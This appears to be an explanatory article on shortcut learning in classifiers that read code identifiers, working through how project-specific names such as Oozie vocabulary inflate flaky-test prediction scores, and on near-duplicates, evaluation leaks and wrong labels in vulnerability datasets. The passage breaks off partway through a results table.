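# Shortcut learning in text classifiers trained on code identifiers

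## What these classifiers read and what a shortcut is

Developers and researchers train classifiers to predict properties of source code without running it, such as whether a test is unreliable or a function has a security flaw. Many of these classifiers treat code as text, including its identifiers, the names that programmers choose for variables, functions, classes and the like. Identifiers account for almost 70% of the characters in code, according to Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*. A classifier can score highly on its benchmark but poorly on a codebase from outside it. This often happens because the classifier used names to recognize which project the code came from, and the project predicted the label well within the benchmark. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

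### From code to features

Here is a short Java test for an imaginary product named Orion. It submits a job to a server, waits half a second and checks that the job has finished.

```java
@Test
public void testJobFinishes() throws Exception {
    OrionClient client = new OrionClient(port);
    client.submitJob(job);
    Thread.sleep(500);
    assertTrue(client.isFinished(job));
}
```

A simple pipeline turns it into features like this:

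| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Extract the identifiers | Test, testJobFinishes, Exception, OrionClient, client, port, submitJob, job, Thread, sleep, assertTrue, isFinished |
| Split them at capitals and underscores | Test, test, Job, Finishes, Exception, Orion, Client, client, port, submit, Job, job, Thread, sleep, assert, True, is, Finished |
| Lower-case them and drop repeats | assert, client, exception, finished, finishes, is, job, orion, port, sleep, submit, test, thread, true |

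Each entry in the last row is a token, a unit of text given to the classifier. The final step converts the tokens into a bag of words, which records which tokens occur but not their order. If the training data contain 5,000 distinct tokens, this test becomes a list of 5,000 zeros and ones, with fourteen ones. The list doesn't show whether the `sleep` came before or after the assertion. It also represents `sleep`, which relates to timing, in the same way as `orion`, a product name.

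*What is the Vocabulary of Flaky Tests?* (Camara, Endo and colleagues, 2021) describes a pipeline that also strips word endings, so that "finishes" and "finished" become one token, and removes very common words such as "is". It adds the number of lines and counts of 56 Java keywords as features. In the paper's example, the token "stuff" comes from quoted text inside the test, so not every feature is strictly a name. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in Swift* (Medeiros, Silva and Miranda, 2026) describes a pipeline for Apple's Swift language that replaces the zeros and ones with weights that are larger for tokens rare in the rest of the data. It also counts pairs of neighbouring tokens as features, which preserves a little of the token order.

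Splitting turns many names that only one project uses into words that other projects use as well. Karampatsis, Babii and colleagues (2020), in *Big Code != Big Vocabulary*, counted 11.6 million distinct tokens in a corpus of more than 13,000 Java projects when they left names whole. About 42% of the vocabulary in a separate set of test projects never occurred in the training projects. After splitting, the vocabulary fell to 1.27 million and the unseen share to 8%. Splitting doesn't help with "orion", which is already a single word. Efstathiou and Spinellis (2019), in *Semantic Source Code Models Using Identifier Embeddings*, kept names whole because splitting and lower-casing gave them poorer results when they trained numerical representations of identifiers.

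A pre-trained code model such as CodeBERT reads the same text as an ordered sequence and computes one vector for the whole piece, on which a classifier can be trained. CodeBERT (Feng, Guo and colleagues, *CodeBERT*, 2020) is a neural network with 125 million parameters. Its tokenizer splits unfamiliar names into fragments, so no code token comes out as "unknown", according to *CommitBERT* (2021). The word "Orion" therefore reaches CodeBERT too, whole or in pieces.

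### The two tasks and their labels

A flaky test is a software test that can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. Medeiros and colleagues give an example from the Firefox browser for iOS, where a test opens the share menu and taps a button once. If the tap arrives while the menu is still sliding into place, the app ignores it and the test fails. If the run is slightly slower, the test passes. Developers usually distinguish such failures from real ones by running the test again. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the software company SAP that these reruns take 500 hours of computing a day for a single product. A classifier that used only the test's text would save much of that time.

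Labels for flaky tests come mostly from reruns or from project history. Medeiros and colleagues ran each test 50 times on unchanged code and labelled it flaky if the outcomes differed. They also searched the projects' histories for fixes to flaky tests and took the version of each test before its fix. Of their 91 flaky tests, 25 came from reruns and 66 from history. They labelled the other 22,349 tests stable, so the base rate, the share of tests that are flaky, is about 0.4%.

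The label "stable" is less reliable than "flaky" because a flaky test can pass every rerun. A test that fails independently in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of passing 50 reruns in a row (0.99 to the power 50) and a 37% chance of passing 100. Gültekin and colleagues describe a data set for which 10,000 runs of each test suite still missed some flaky tests.

Vulnerability detection is the task of deciding whether a function contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as a write past the end of a buffer. Rerunning the function does not settle this, so builders of data sets for this task usually look for commits (recorded changes to a codebase) that repaired a known vulnerability. They label the old version of each repaired function vulnerable and label other functions, or the repaired versions, harmless. A function with an undiscovered flaw is therefore labeled harmless.

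### Reading the scores

Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 tests, 50 of them flaky. A confusion matrix sets its verdicts against the labels:

| | Flagged as flaky | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flaky | 40 | 10 |
| Not flaky | 40 | 910 |

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. A program that flags nothing also gets 95%, so papers on rare properties use other measures.

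Precision is the share of flagged tests that really are flaky: 40 / 80 = 0.50. Recall is the share of flaky tests that the classifier flags: 40 / 50 = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.80 / (0.50 + 0.80) = 0.62

F1 does not count the 910 stable tests that the classifier correctly labelled stable, and it rises with the share of tests that are flaky, so it can be badly misleading. Gültekin and colleagues describe a widely used version of IDoFT, a public collection of flaky tests, in which 3,195 of the 3,813 tests are flaky. A rule that calls every test in it flaky has a precision of 0.84, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91.

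Some papers instead report a weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class in proportion to its size. In the matrix above, the F1 for the stable class is 0.97, so the weighted F1 is 0.96. The same predictions can therefore be reported as a score of 0.62 or 0.96.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells. With TP for the flaky tests flagged, FN for those missed, FP for the stable tests flagged and TN for those passed over:

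MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient here is (40 × 910 − 40 × 10) / √(80 × 50 × 950 × 920) = 0.61. Perfect predictions give 1 and chance-level predictions give 0. A rule that calls everything flaky gives 0 / 0, which analysts count as 0 by convention.

All these numbers depend on a threshold, because most classifiers output a score and someone has to choose the score at which a test is flagged. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the matrix above gives one point on that curve. A ranking with all 50 flaky tests at the top has a PR-AUC of 1, while a random ranking has about 0.05, the base rate. In this literature, "AUC" alone often means the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share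 of stable tests wrongly flagged. Camara and colleagues use it in that sense. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 however rare flaky tests are, so an AUC of 0.9 and a PR-AUC of 0.9 represent very different levels of performance.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions such as real use. One of its examples is close to the situation in code. A network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, it could predict pneumonia fairly well from the hospital's rate while using little information about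 the lungs.

In code, projects take the place of hospitals. Suppose that 80 of the 1,000 tests above belong to Orion, and that 40 of those are flaky because Orion's team runs its tests against a busy shared server. The other 920 tests come from other projects, and 10 of them are flaky. A classifier that flags every test containing the token "orion" and no others would flag 80 tests, 40 of them correctly, and miss 10 flaky ones. These figures match the confusion matrix, so a classifier can reach a recall of 0.80 and an MCC of 0.61 using only a product name.

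"Orion" is a project-specific token, meaning it occurs in only one or a few projects. It is also a shortcut, because it predicts the label in this benchmark but not in data from elsewhere. Not every project-specific token is a shortcut, since some may be unrelated to the label. An ordinary word that one project uses often can also be a shortcut.

### Why training finds it and a random split hides it

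Training adjusts a classifier to lower its loss, a number that grows as the predicted probabilities move away from the labels. With the usual logarithmic loss, a classifier that ignores the code and gives every test a 5% chance of being flaky has an average loss of 0.199. If it uses only the token "orion", it does best by predicting 50% where the token occurs and 1.1% where it does not. The loss falls to 0.111, a cut of 44%, regardless of why "orion" is associated with flakiness. A real sign of trouble, such as a fixed wait before an assertion, also gains weight by lowering the loss, but less loss remains to be reduced once the classifier uses the product name. Geirhos and colleagues add that this type of loss encourages deep networks to stop learning once they have a simple predictor.

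The usual check, testing on a random split, does not catch the problem. The experimenter shuffles all the examples and sets some aside for testing, 20% in the study that Camara and colleagues replicated. About 64 of Orion's 80 tests then go into the training data and 16 into the test data, with roughly half flaky in each. The rule about "orion" scores as well on the held-out tests as it did in training. It has not overfitted in the textbook sense, because it holds for new examples as long as they come from the same projects. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that test data drawn the same way as the training data cannot separate a shortcut from the intended solution.

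A cross-project split puts each project entirely in either the training data or the test data. If Orion is in the training data, the test data contain no Orion tests. The token therefore never occurs there, so the rule flags nothing and its recall drops from 0.80 to 0. This is one kind of out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data. Another kind holds back the most recent code. Geirhos and colleagues find that even very large data sets usually contain many shortcuts, so adding more data of the same sort does not replace out-of-distribution testing.

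### Why code invites it

Code has unusually many tokens like "orion". Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017) point out in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?* that programmers keep coining names, whereas new words soon become rare in English text. Programmers use each new name repeatedly in a small part of the code and often nowhere else.

In *Using the Uniqueness of Global Identifiers to Determine the Provenance of Python*, Sun, German and Zacchiroli (2023) measured how much names differ between projects, using 11.2 million distinct class and function names from about 244,000 Python packages. Of these names, 76% occurred in a single package and 93% in at most three. Three of the less common names in a piece of code were enough to narrow its origin to three packages or fewer in 89% of cases. The researchers were building a tool to trace copied code, but a classifier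 can unintentionally learn to recognize a project from the same names.

Those figures somewhat overstate how distinctive the tokens in a bag of words are. Common names recur so often (53,413 packages define something called `main`) that a name drawn at random from all the packages' lists is unique only 32% of the time. Sun and colleagues also counted whole names, and splitting names into words makes the tokens less distinctive. Combinations of ordinary words can still identify a project. The Java test that Camara and colleagues print yields "channel", "buffer", "encoder", "metrics" and "flush", and a programmer who saw these words together would guess that the code handles networking.

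Names can still be useful evidence. The case for using them rests on the naturalness hypothesis, the hypothesis that human-written code is repetitive and statistically predictable, much like ordinary language. Programmers write for other programmers as well as for the machine, so they prefer familiar forms and descriptive names. A function called `waitForServer` probably does wait for a server, and a test that calls it probably depends on timing.

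Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) proposed the hypothesis in *On the Naturalness of Software* and tested it with a simple model that predicts each token from the few before it. They measured the model's average surprise in bits per token, where lower means more predictable. English averaged just under 8 bits, and Java code far less, under 2 bits in some cases. They then trained a model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. Every project was more predictable from its own code than from any other project's. Much of the regularity that makes code learnable is therefore specific to each project, and Hindle and colleagues remark that "each project has its own vocabulary".

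Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) link the hypothesis directly to shortcut learning. Names help prediction in ordinary code because they correlate with what the code does, but renaming a local variable throughout a function doesn't change how the function runs. When the researchers made such changes, the language models they tested generally performed worse, and misleading names often biased the answers towards the wrong meaning.

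## A worked case: predicting flaky tests from their vocabulary

In the Orion example, the product name accounts for the whole score by construction, but a published score comes with no such explanation. Pinto, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *What is the Vocabulary of Flaky Tests?*, predicted flaky tests from the words in their code and reached an F1 of 0.95. Camara and colleagues later replicated the study under the same main title. The original paper includes counts for each project and for the most informative words, which are enough to estimate how much of the 0.95 a classifier could get from recognizing the project.

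### Where the tests came from

The flaky tests came from a public benchmark that other researchers had built with DeFlaker, a tool that monitors which code each test runs. DeFlaker marks a test as flaky if it passed before a code change and fails afterward without running any of the changed code. Pinto and colleagues used 1,403 of these tests, from 21 Java projects.

The benchmark lists no non-flaky tests, so the researchers had to find their own. They ran the test suites of 24 projects 100 times each, on the latest version of the code, and kept the 62,979 tests whose outcome never changed. The reruns also exposed 86 flaky tests. Of these, 47 failed only once in 100 runs, so some of the 62,979 are probably flaky too.

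The researchers drew 1,403 tests at random from this pool, to match the number of flaky ones. They alternated between tests longer and shorter than the median flaky test, which gave the two groups nearly the same median length and made length less useful as a clue. They describe no similar matching by project. They trained on a random 80% of the 2,806 tests and tested on the other 20%, about 560 tests.

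The features were the same as in the pipeline described earlier. Each identifier contributed both its parts and its full name, so `getStatus` became "get", "status" and "getstatus". The researchers dropped features that had little association with the label.

### The scores

They trained five kinds of classifier. The best was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees (100 here), each trained on a random part of the data.

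| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Pinto and colleagues then removed features one group at a time. Leaving out stemming, stop-word removal or the line count did not change the forest's F1, but leaving out the identifiers lowered it from 0.95 to 0.79. The drop is larger than it looks, because half of these tests are flaky and a classifier that flags every test gets an F1 of 0.67. MCC fell from 0.90 to 0.56 for the forest and from 0.85 to 0.40 for the support vector machine, so much of the performance came from the identifiers.

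With only five trees, the forest still had an F1 of 0.91, which suggests that a modest number of tokens provided most of the predictive information.

### How informative one word is

To find out which tokens mattered, Pinto and colleagues ranked them by information gain, the amount by which knowing whether a token occurs reduces uncertainty about the label. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. If a share p of a group of tests is flaky, the group's entropy is

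H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 when half the tests are flaky and 0 when all or none are. The top token was "job", with these counts:

| | Flaky | Non-flaky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "job" | 524 | 4 | 528 |
| Does not contain "job" | 879 | 1,399 | 2,278 |
| All tests | 1,403 | 1,403 | 2,806 |

Before anyone looks at the words, the entropy is H(0.5) = 1 bit. Among the 528 tests with "job", 99.2% are flaky and the entropy is 0.064. Among the other 2,278, 38.6% are flaky and it is 0.962. The average, weighted by group size, is

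(528 / 2,806) × 0.064 + (2,278 / 2,806) × 0.962 = 0.793

The gain is 1 − 0.793 = 0.207 bits, so this one word removes about a fifth of the uncertainty. The published figure is 0.2053. Counts of 525 and 5 would give 0.205, so one extra test in each group could explain the difference.

The same calculation reproduces most of the other published gains to within about 0.002. It fails for "oozie", "coordinator", "workflow" and "xml", whose published gains are too large for their counts. For example, "workflow" and "jpa" both appear in 207 flaky tests and no non-flaky ones, but their published gains are 0.0914 and 0.0781. The gain for "oozie" would fit about 346 flaky tests, but the published count is 274. These slips don't change the argument below, but they are a good reason to recompute a published table when it includes the counts.

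Information gain measures how strongly a word is associated with the label in one collection of tests. A word related to a cause of flakiness can therefore have the same gain as a word that only identifies a project with many flaky tests.

### Whose words they are

Pinto and colleagues also counted the projects in which each token occurs. Twelve of their top 20 features are listed here:

| Token | Flaky tests (projects) | Non-flaky tests (projects) | Gain |
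|---|---|---|---|
| job | 524 (2) | 4 (1) | 0.2053 |
| table | 406 (4) | 8 (2) | 0.1449 |
| id | 522 (9) | 52 (4) | 0.1419 |
| action | 387 (3) | 8 (2) | 0.1366 |
| oozie | 274 (1) | 0 | 0.1360 |
| services | 371 (2) | 7 (1) | 0.1310 |
| coord | 307 (1) | 0 | 0.1192 |
| coordinator | 258 (1) | 0 | 0.1070 |
| workflow | 207 (1) | 0 | 0.0914 |
| jpaservice | 200 (1) | 0 | 0.0753 |
| wf | 192 (1) | 0 | 0.0721 |
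| coordinatorjob | 184 (1) | 0 | 0.0689 |

Seven of these tokens, from "oozie" and "coord" down to "coordinatorjob", occur in the flaky tests of a single project and in no non-flaky test. The project is Oozie, a workflow engine that manages jobs on Hadoop, a system for processing large data sets. Only Oozie has as many as 307 flaky tests, so "coord" must come from there, and the other six are clearly Oozie vocabulary ("wf" is short for workflow).

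Of the top 20 features, 18 are words taken from names, and 13 of those occur in the flaky tests of only one or two projects. The word "job" is less general than it sounds, because the 524 flaky tests that contain it all come from Oozie and Hadoop. Hadoop has only 305 flaky tests in total, so at least 219 of the 524 are from Oozie.

The project table shows why one project's words rank so high. The last two columns below are not in the paper. They are estimates based on the assumption that the researchers' sample included the same share of non-flaky tests from every project, 2.23% (1,403 of 62,979).

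| Project | Flaky tests | Non-flaky tests available | Expected in the sample | Flaky share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oozie | 856 | 729 | 16 | 98% |
| Hadoop | 305 | 4,475 | 100 | 75% |
| Achilles | 67 | 8 | 0 | over 99% |
| OkHttp | 66 | 1,663 | 37 | 64% |
| 21 others | 109 | 56,104 | 1,250 | 8% |

Oozie supplies 61% of the flaky tests and, on this assumption, about 1% of the non-flaky ones. Any word that is common in Oozie and rare elsewhere will have a high information gain, whatever it means. Knowing that a test comes from Oozie would give a gain of about 0.37 bits, well above the 0.21 bits for "job".

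### A rule that uses only the project's name

Pinto and colleagues did not run a baseline to test how well someone could do on this benchmark without looking at the code. The figures here are a new calculation from their project table, again assuming proportional sampling.

A rule that labels every test from Oozie or Hadoop as flaky would catch 1,161 flaky tests (856 + 305), wrongly flag 116 non-flaky ones (16 + 100), and miss the remaining 242 flaky tests.

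Precision = 1,161 / 1,277 = 0.91

Recall = 1,161 / 1,403 = 0.83

F1 = 2 × 1,161 / (2 × 1,161 + 116 + 242) = 0.87

Adding Achilles, a tool for working with the Cassandra database, and OkHttp, a library for web requests, catches 133 more flaky tests, adds about 37 false alarms, and raises the F1 to 0.91. Four small projects (Ambari, Orbit, Oryx and Togglz) should also have more flaky than non-flaky tests in the sample, and including them raises the F1 to 0.92.

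| What the rule flags | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oozie and Hadoop | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Also Achilles and OkHttp | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Also the four small projects | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Random forest, as published | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

As with Orion, a random split does not protect against such a rule, because about 685 of Oozie's flaky tests land in the training data and 171 in the test data.

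Much of the rule's F1 comes from balancing the two groups. Applied to all 64,382 tests, "flaky if from Oozie or Hadoop" would raise 5,204 false alarms instead of 116. Its precision would be 0.18 and its F1 0.30.

Proportional sampling is the weak assumption, because matching on length may have favoured projects with long tests. The exact pool is also slightly uncertain, since *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (Berndt, Nochta and Bach, 2026) lists the released data as 44,011 non-flaky and 1,370 flaky tests. However, the result does not depend heavily on the exact shares. If the sample contained twice as many non-flaky tests from Oozie and Hadoop as assumed, the two-project rule would still have an F1 of 0.83.

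The forest never received the project's name as a feature, and nothing here proves that it reconstructed the name from the tokens. The calculation shows only that a classifier can reach an F1 in the low 0.90s without learning anything about flakiness, so a score of 0.95 is poor evidence that the forest learned much about it. Still, the forest's precision and recall imply mistakes on about 5% of tests, against about 9% for the best project rule in the table. Something other than the project's name has to account for that gap.

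### What the missing Oozie tests could mean

The sample should include about 16 non-flaky Oozie tests, yet none contains "coord", a token that occurs in 307 of Oozie's 856 flaky tests (36%). If the token were equally common in the project's non-flaky tests, about six of the 16 would contain it, and the chance of finding none would be below one in a thousand. Pinto and colleagues also list the projects whose non-flaky tests contain "job", "table", "id" and "action", and Oozie is missing from all four lists.

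The sample may contain hardly any non-flaky Oozie tests, in which case Oozie's name predicts the label even better than the baseline assumes. Or it may contain some that use different words from the flaky ones. The words would then separate tests within Oozie, which a useful classifier has to do. The published counts don't show which is true.

Even a real difference in wording between Oozie's flaky and non-flaky tests could come from the age of the code. The non-flaky tests come from the latest version of each project, while the flaky ones come from older versions. In the version of the DeFlaker data that Haben, Habchi and colleagues used in *A Replication Study on the Usability of Code Vocabulary*, all of Oozie's flaky tests date from between March and May 2013. If the project later renamed or reorganized its code, a classifier could tell old Oozie code from new and appear to be detecting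 flakiness.

### The explanation Pinto and colleagues give

Pinto and colleagues interpret the list differently. They point out that "job", "table" and "action" are words for work that happens elsewhere, on another machine or in a queue of events. A test that hands over such work fails if it doesn't wait long enough for the work to finish. This explanation is plausible on its face, and they cite an earlier analysis of fixes to flaky tests in which the most common cause, at 45% of cases, was not waiting properly for an asynchronous call (one that returns before its work is finished).

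The paper supports this interpretation with examples. A Hadoop test containing "job" more than ten times starts a job that is bound to fail and checks that cleanup doesn't hang, all within a ten-second limit. Another test, which uses "table" frequently, creates a database table and has to wait for it to come online before reading its structure. Both tests contain a believable source of flakiness that is closely connected to the frequent word.

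Their example for "action" is weaker. They think this Oozie test probably fails because it makes a remote call, but the code they print shows no such call, although they omit the end of the test for space. The printed code creates an object inside the test, calls it with empty arguments and checks how it converts an error. "Action" is also Oozie's ordinary term for one step of a workflow, so it would appear in many of the project's tests whether or not they are flaky.

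The keyword `throws` raises a similar doubt. It is the only feature in the top 20 associated with non-flaky tests, and Pinto and colleagues conjecture that proper exception handling helps to prevent flakiness. In Java, however, `throws` only declares that a method may pass an exception to its caller, and does not handle the exception. How often programmers use it depends a good deal on their team's habits, so its association with the label could also reflect which project a test came from.

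Pinto and colleagues also ask why words predict flakiness so well, and answer with the counts. A rule that flags every test containing "job" would have a precision of 99.2%. That explains how the classifier could score so highly, but not why the word and the label occur together in these projects. The researchers say they cannot claim that the result generalizes beyond the tests they studied.

Pinto and colleagues' own reruns are some evidence against the idea that Oozie's vocabulary marks inherently unreliable work. The 86 flaky tests they found in the latest versions came from six projects, which did not include Oozie or Hadoop. The maintainers may have fixed the old problems, as Pinto and colleagues suggest, and 100 runs in a steady environment can miss many flaky tests. But if submitting jobs to a coordinator were enough to make a test flaky, some failures should have appeared in Oozie,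 whose purpose is to coordinate jobs.

### Evidence that could decide between the explanations

The most direct check is to compare flaky and stable tests from the same version of Oozie, so that neither the project nor the age of the code can explain a difference between them. The token "coord" appears in 36% of Oozie's flaky tests. If it appears in about 36% of the stable tests too, it doesn't help predict which Oozie tests are flaky, and its gain of 0.12 comes entirely from identifying the project. If it appears in only 5% of them, it does separate the two groups, and someone can then read the tests to see whether waiting for remote work is the reason.

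Testing the classifier on projects it wasn't trained on is a stricter check. If "job" and "table" matter because they refer to remote work, a forest trained without Oozie should still find many of Oozie's flaky tests and classify most of its stable ones correctly. If the forest mainly recognizes projects, its MCC on Oozie should fall towards 0. Hadoop would also have to be left out of the training data, because Oozie runs Hadoop jobs and the two share much of their vocabulary. That would leave only 242 flaky tests to train on, so a poor result could be partly due to the shortage of examples.

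A poor result could also mean that other projects use different words for remote work. In a single large product at the software company SAP, Berndt and colleagues found that the token most closely associated with flakiness was "virtual", which there refers mostly to tables stored on a remote system. Because all the tests came from one product, the product's identity could not help to tell them apart. The finding therefore supports the general idea that names can indicate remote work, but it gives little support to the particular list of words from Oozie and Hadoop.

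Replications on open-source code had mixed results. Camara and colleagues reproduced the high scores but found lower recall when they applied the trained models to other data. Haben and colleagues trained a separate forest for each project, which removes project identity as a clue, and the MCC within OkHttp was only 0.39 on a random split. For Oozie, they had 1,039 flaky tests but only 44 non-flaky ones, too few to draw a conclusion.

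## Checking the data set before training

The Oozie calculation required no trained classifier, only the number of flaky and stable tests in each project. Other checks on the data take about as little work, and each would have exposed a problem in a published benchmark or study. The check for duplicates comes first because removing them changes every later count.

### Near-duplicates

Programmers often copy a file, change a few names and keep both versions. If one version is in the training data and the other is in the test data, a classifier can classify the second correctly by memorizing the first. If a test example has one copy, a random split that puts 80% of the data in training has an 80% chance of putting that copy there.

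Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, describes a way to find copies that are not exact. A program extracts the identifiers and literals (fixed values such as numbers and quoted text) from each file. It then compares files in pairs by their Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two files share divided by the number that occur in either:

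J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Allamanis compares the names and values in two files using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared items divided by the number in the files' union. He calculates it once for distinct items and once counting repeats. Two files are duplicates if the first result is above 0.8 and the second is above 0.7. Suppose someone copies a test with 25 distinct names and values and changes two of them. The versions share 23 of 27 distinct items, so the first result is 0.85. If each version has 60 items counting repeats, and 52 match, the second result is 52 / 68 = 0.76, so the pair counts as a duplicate.

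Allamanis inspected 200 of the pairs the program reported and found no false matches. However, the method skips files with fewer than 20 identifiers, so it would skip the Orion test, which has only 16 even counting repeats. Checking short tests therefore requires lowering this minimum and reading a sample of the matches, because short tests can resemble each other by chance.

Allamanis examined ten code data sets whose builders had already tried to remove exact copies. Surplus near-copies still made up between 5% and 69% of each data set. In Java-Large, which has 1.9 million files, a random split left about 24% of the test files with a near-copy in the training data. Splitting by project lowered this to 9%, so a cross-project split helps but doesn't replace checking for near-copies.

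To measure the effect on scores, Allamanis trained models on data that included copies. The test data then either included files with copies in the training data or left them out:

| Task | Measure | Copies in test data | No copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | Accuracy | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Predict the next token, identifiers only | Accuracy | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Name a variable | Accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% |
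| Name a method | F1 | 51.0% | 44.7% |

Test examples with copies in the training set more than doubled the accuracy on identifiers, which are the main input of the classifiers discussed here. These tasks involve choosing a name rather than a yes-or-no answer, so the size of the effect may differ for these classifiers, but copies inflate their accuracy in the same way. If 24% of test examples have a training copy, and a classifier gets 95% of those and 60% of the others right, its reported accuracy is 68%, but its accuracy on new code would be 60%.

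The effect of duplicates also grew with network size in Allamanis's experiments, so a larger model can score higher just by memorizing more of the training data. Allamanis recommends a nearest-neighbour baseline, which gives each test example the label of the most similar training example. If this baseline does nearly as well as the classifier, duplicates may be the reason.

Near-duplicates of training examples sometimes belong in the test data. A team that will run its classifier on software tests copied from older ones should expect near-duplicates there. The team can report separate scores for test examples with and without a near-duplicate in the training data, because a simple lookup would handle the first group.

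Vulnerability data sets also contain functions that appear in both the training and test sets. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, compared the vulnerable functions in four test sets with the corresponding training functions, ignoring spaces and line breaks. In CVEfixes, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training set, as did 12.7% in BigVul, one of the two most widely used data sets. DiverseVul still had 3.3%, although its builders had removed duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. They hadn't removed the spacing first, so copies that differed by a single space had different hashes.

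The labels within each group of duplicates are worth checking. Copies with the same label inflate the score, while copies with opposite labels often mean that a label is wrong. Ding and colleagues found identical functions with opposite labels in BigVul. They built a cleaner data set, PrimeVul, but *Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports ten pairs of similar functions with opposite labels in one of PrimeVul's test sets. The two functions in one pair, from the programming language mruby, have identical text. One is labeled "harmless" because a commit had just repaired one flaw, and the other is labeled "vulnerable" because a second flaw was still there.

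### Leaks through time and through the experiment's own code

A random split of vulnerability data can put a repaired function in the training data and its older, vulnerable version in the test data. It can also divide the functions from one repair between the two sets. To prevent this, Ding and colleagues sorted PrimeVul by commit date. They used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, and kept all functions from the same commit in the same set.

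Other leaks are in the program that runs the experiment, so inspecting the data won't reveal them. Flakify, a flaky-test classifier based on CodeBERT, had a published F1 of 0.98 on IDoFT. Its developers used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and runs ten rounds, each training on nine parts and testing on the remaining one. Every round should start with a fresh copy of the model.

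Rahman, Dutta and Shi (2025), who built FlakeBench, a collection of flaky and stable tests, found that Flakify's program reused one copy of the model in every round. In round 1, the model trained on parts 2 to 10 of the data. In round 2, the program tested it on part 2, whose labels had already been used to train it. The same was true of the test data in every later round.

Gültekin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fresh model in each round. The weighted F1 on IDoFT fell from 0.95 to 0.88. On FlakeFlagger, a data set with labels from 10,000 reruns, the F1 for flaky tests fell from 0.79 to 0.64. The IDoFT score dropped in nine of the ten rounds, which is consistent with a leak that affects every round except the first. They found the same fault in Flakify's evaluation on held-out projects, where it is harder to suspect because the split was correct. A later detector, FlakyQ, has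 the same fault because it reused Flakify's code.

Shuffling the labels at random and rerunning the whole experiment can reveal whether test labels leaked into training. With meaningless labels, the MCC on the test data should be close to 0. If it is clearly higher, the model must have seen the test labels. The check works because large networks can memorize arbitrary answers. *Memorization and Generalization in Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Alipour and colleagues, 2021) reports almost indistinguishable training curves for code models trained on real and nonsensical labels. Shuffling doesn't reveal duplicates, however, because it gives two copies unrelated labels.

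### Wrong labels

The training curves in that experiment also show little sign of noisy labels, so someone has to read a sample of the data. This matters especially for vulnerability data, because the repairs that supply the labels often also change functions that have no flaw. For example, a programmer who fixes a buffer overflow by adding a size parameter to a function must also edit every function that calls it.

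For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), two security researchers independently examined 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three data sets, reading the repair and any public report of the flaw. They judged 39% of the labels correct in BigVul, 47% in Devign and 65% in DiverseVul. In BigVul, nearly half of the wrong labels were on functions edited only because of a repair elsewhere. In Devign, more than half came from commits that weren't security repairs, because its builders had looked for repairs by searching commit messages for security-related words.

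Ding and colleagues give lower figures. They report 24% for Devign, from their own reading of 50 functions, and cite an earlier study for BigVul (25%) and DiverseVul (60%). The gap for Devign is too large to be sampling error alone, so the two teams probably applied different standards. The check therefore needs a written rule for borderline cases.

Label errors limit how well a detector can score, even if it flags exactly the functions with a real flaw. If 39% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels and all its "harmless" labels are right, such a detector has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.39 and an F1 of 0.56. If only 25% of the "vulnerable" labels are right, its F1 is 0.40. The best published F1 on BigVul is 0.96. A classifier can only reach that by reproducing the incorrect labels too, which means it has learned which functions security commits tend to touch.

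To build PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues merged four existing data sets, removed duplicates and labeled a function vulnerable only if it met one of two rules. Under the first, it had to be the only function that a security commit changed. Under the second, the public description of the flaw had to name the function, or name its file if the commit changed no other function in that file. In samples they checked by hand, the first rule gave correct labels 86% of the time and the second 92%. The final data set has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions from 755 projects.

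They then trained five code models on BigVul and tested them on both data sets. These are the F1 scores of two of them:

| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
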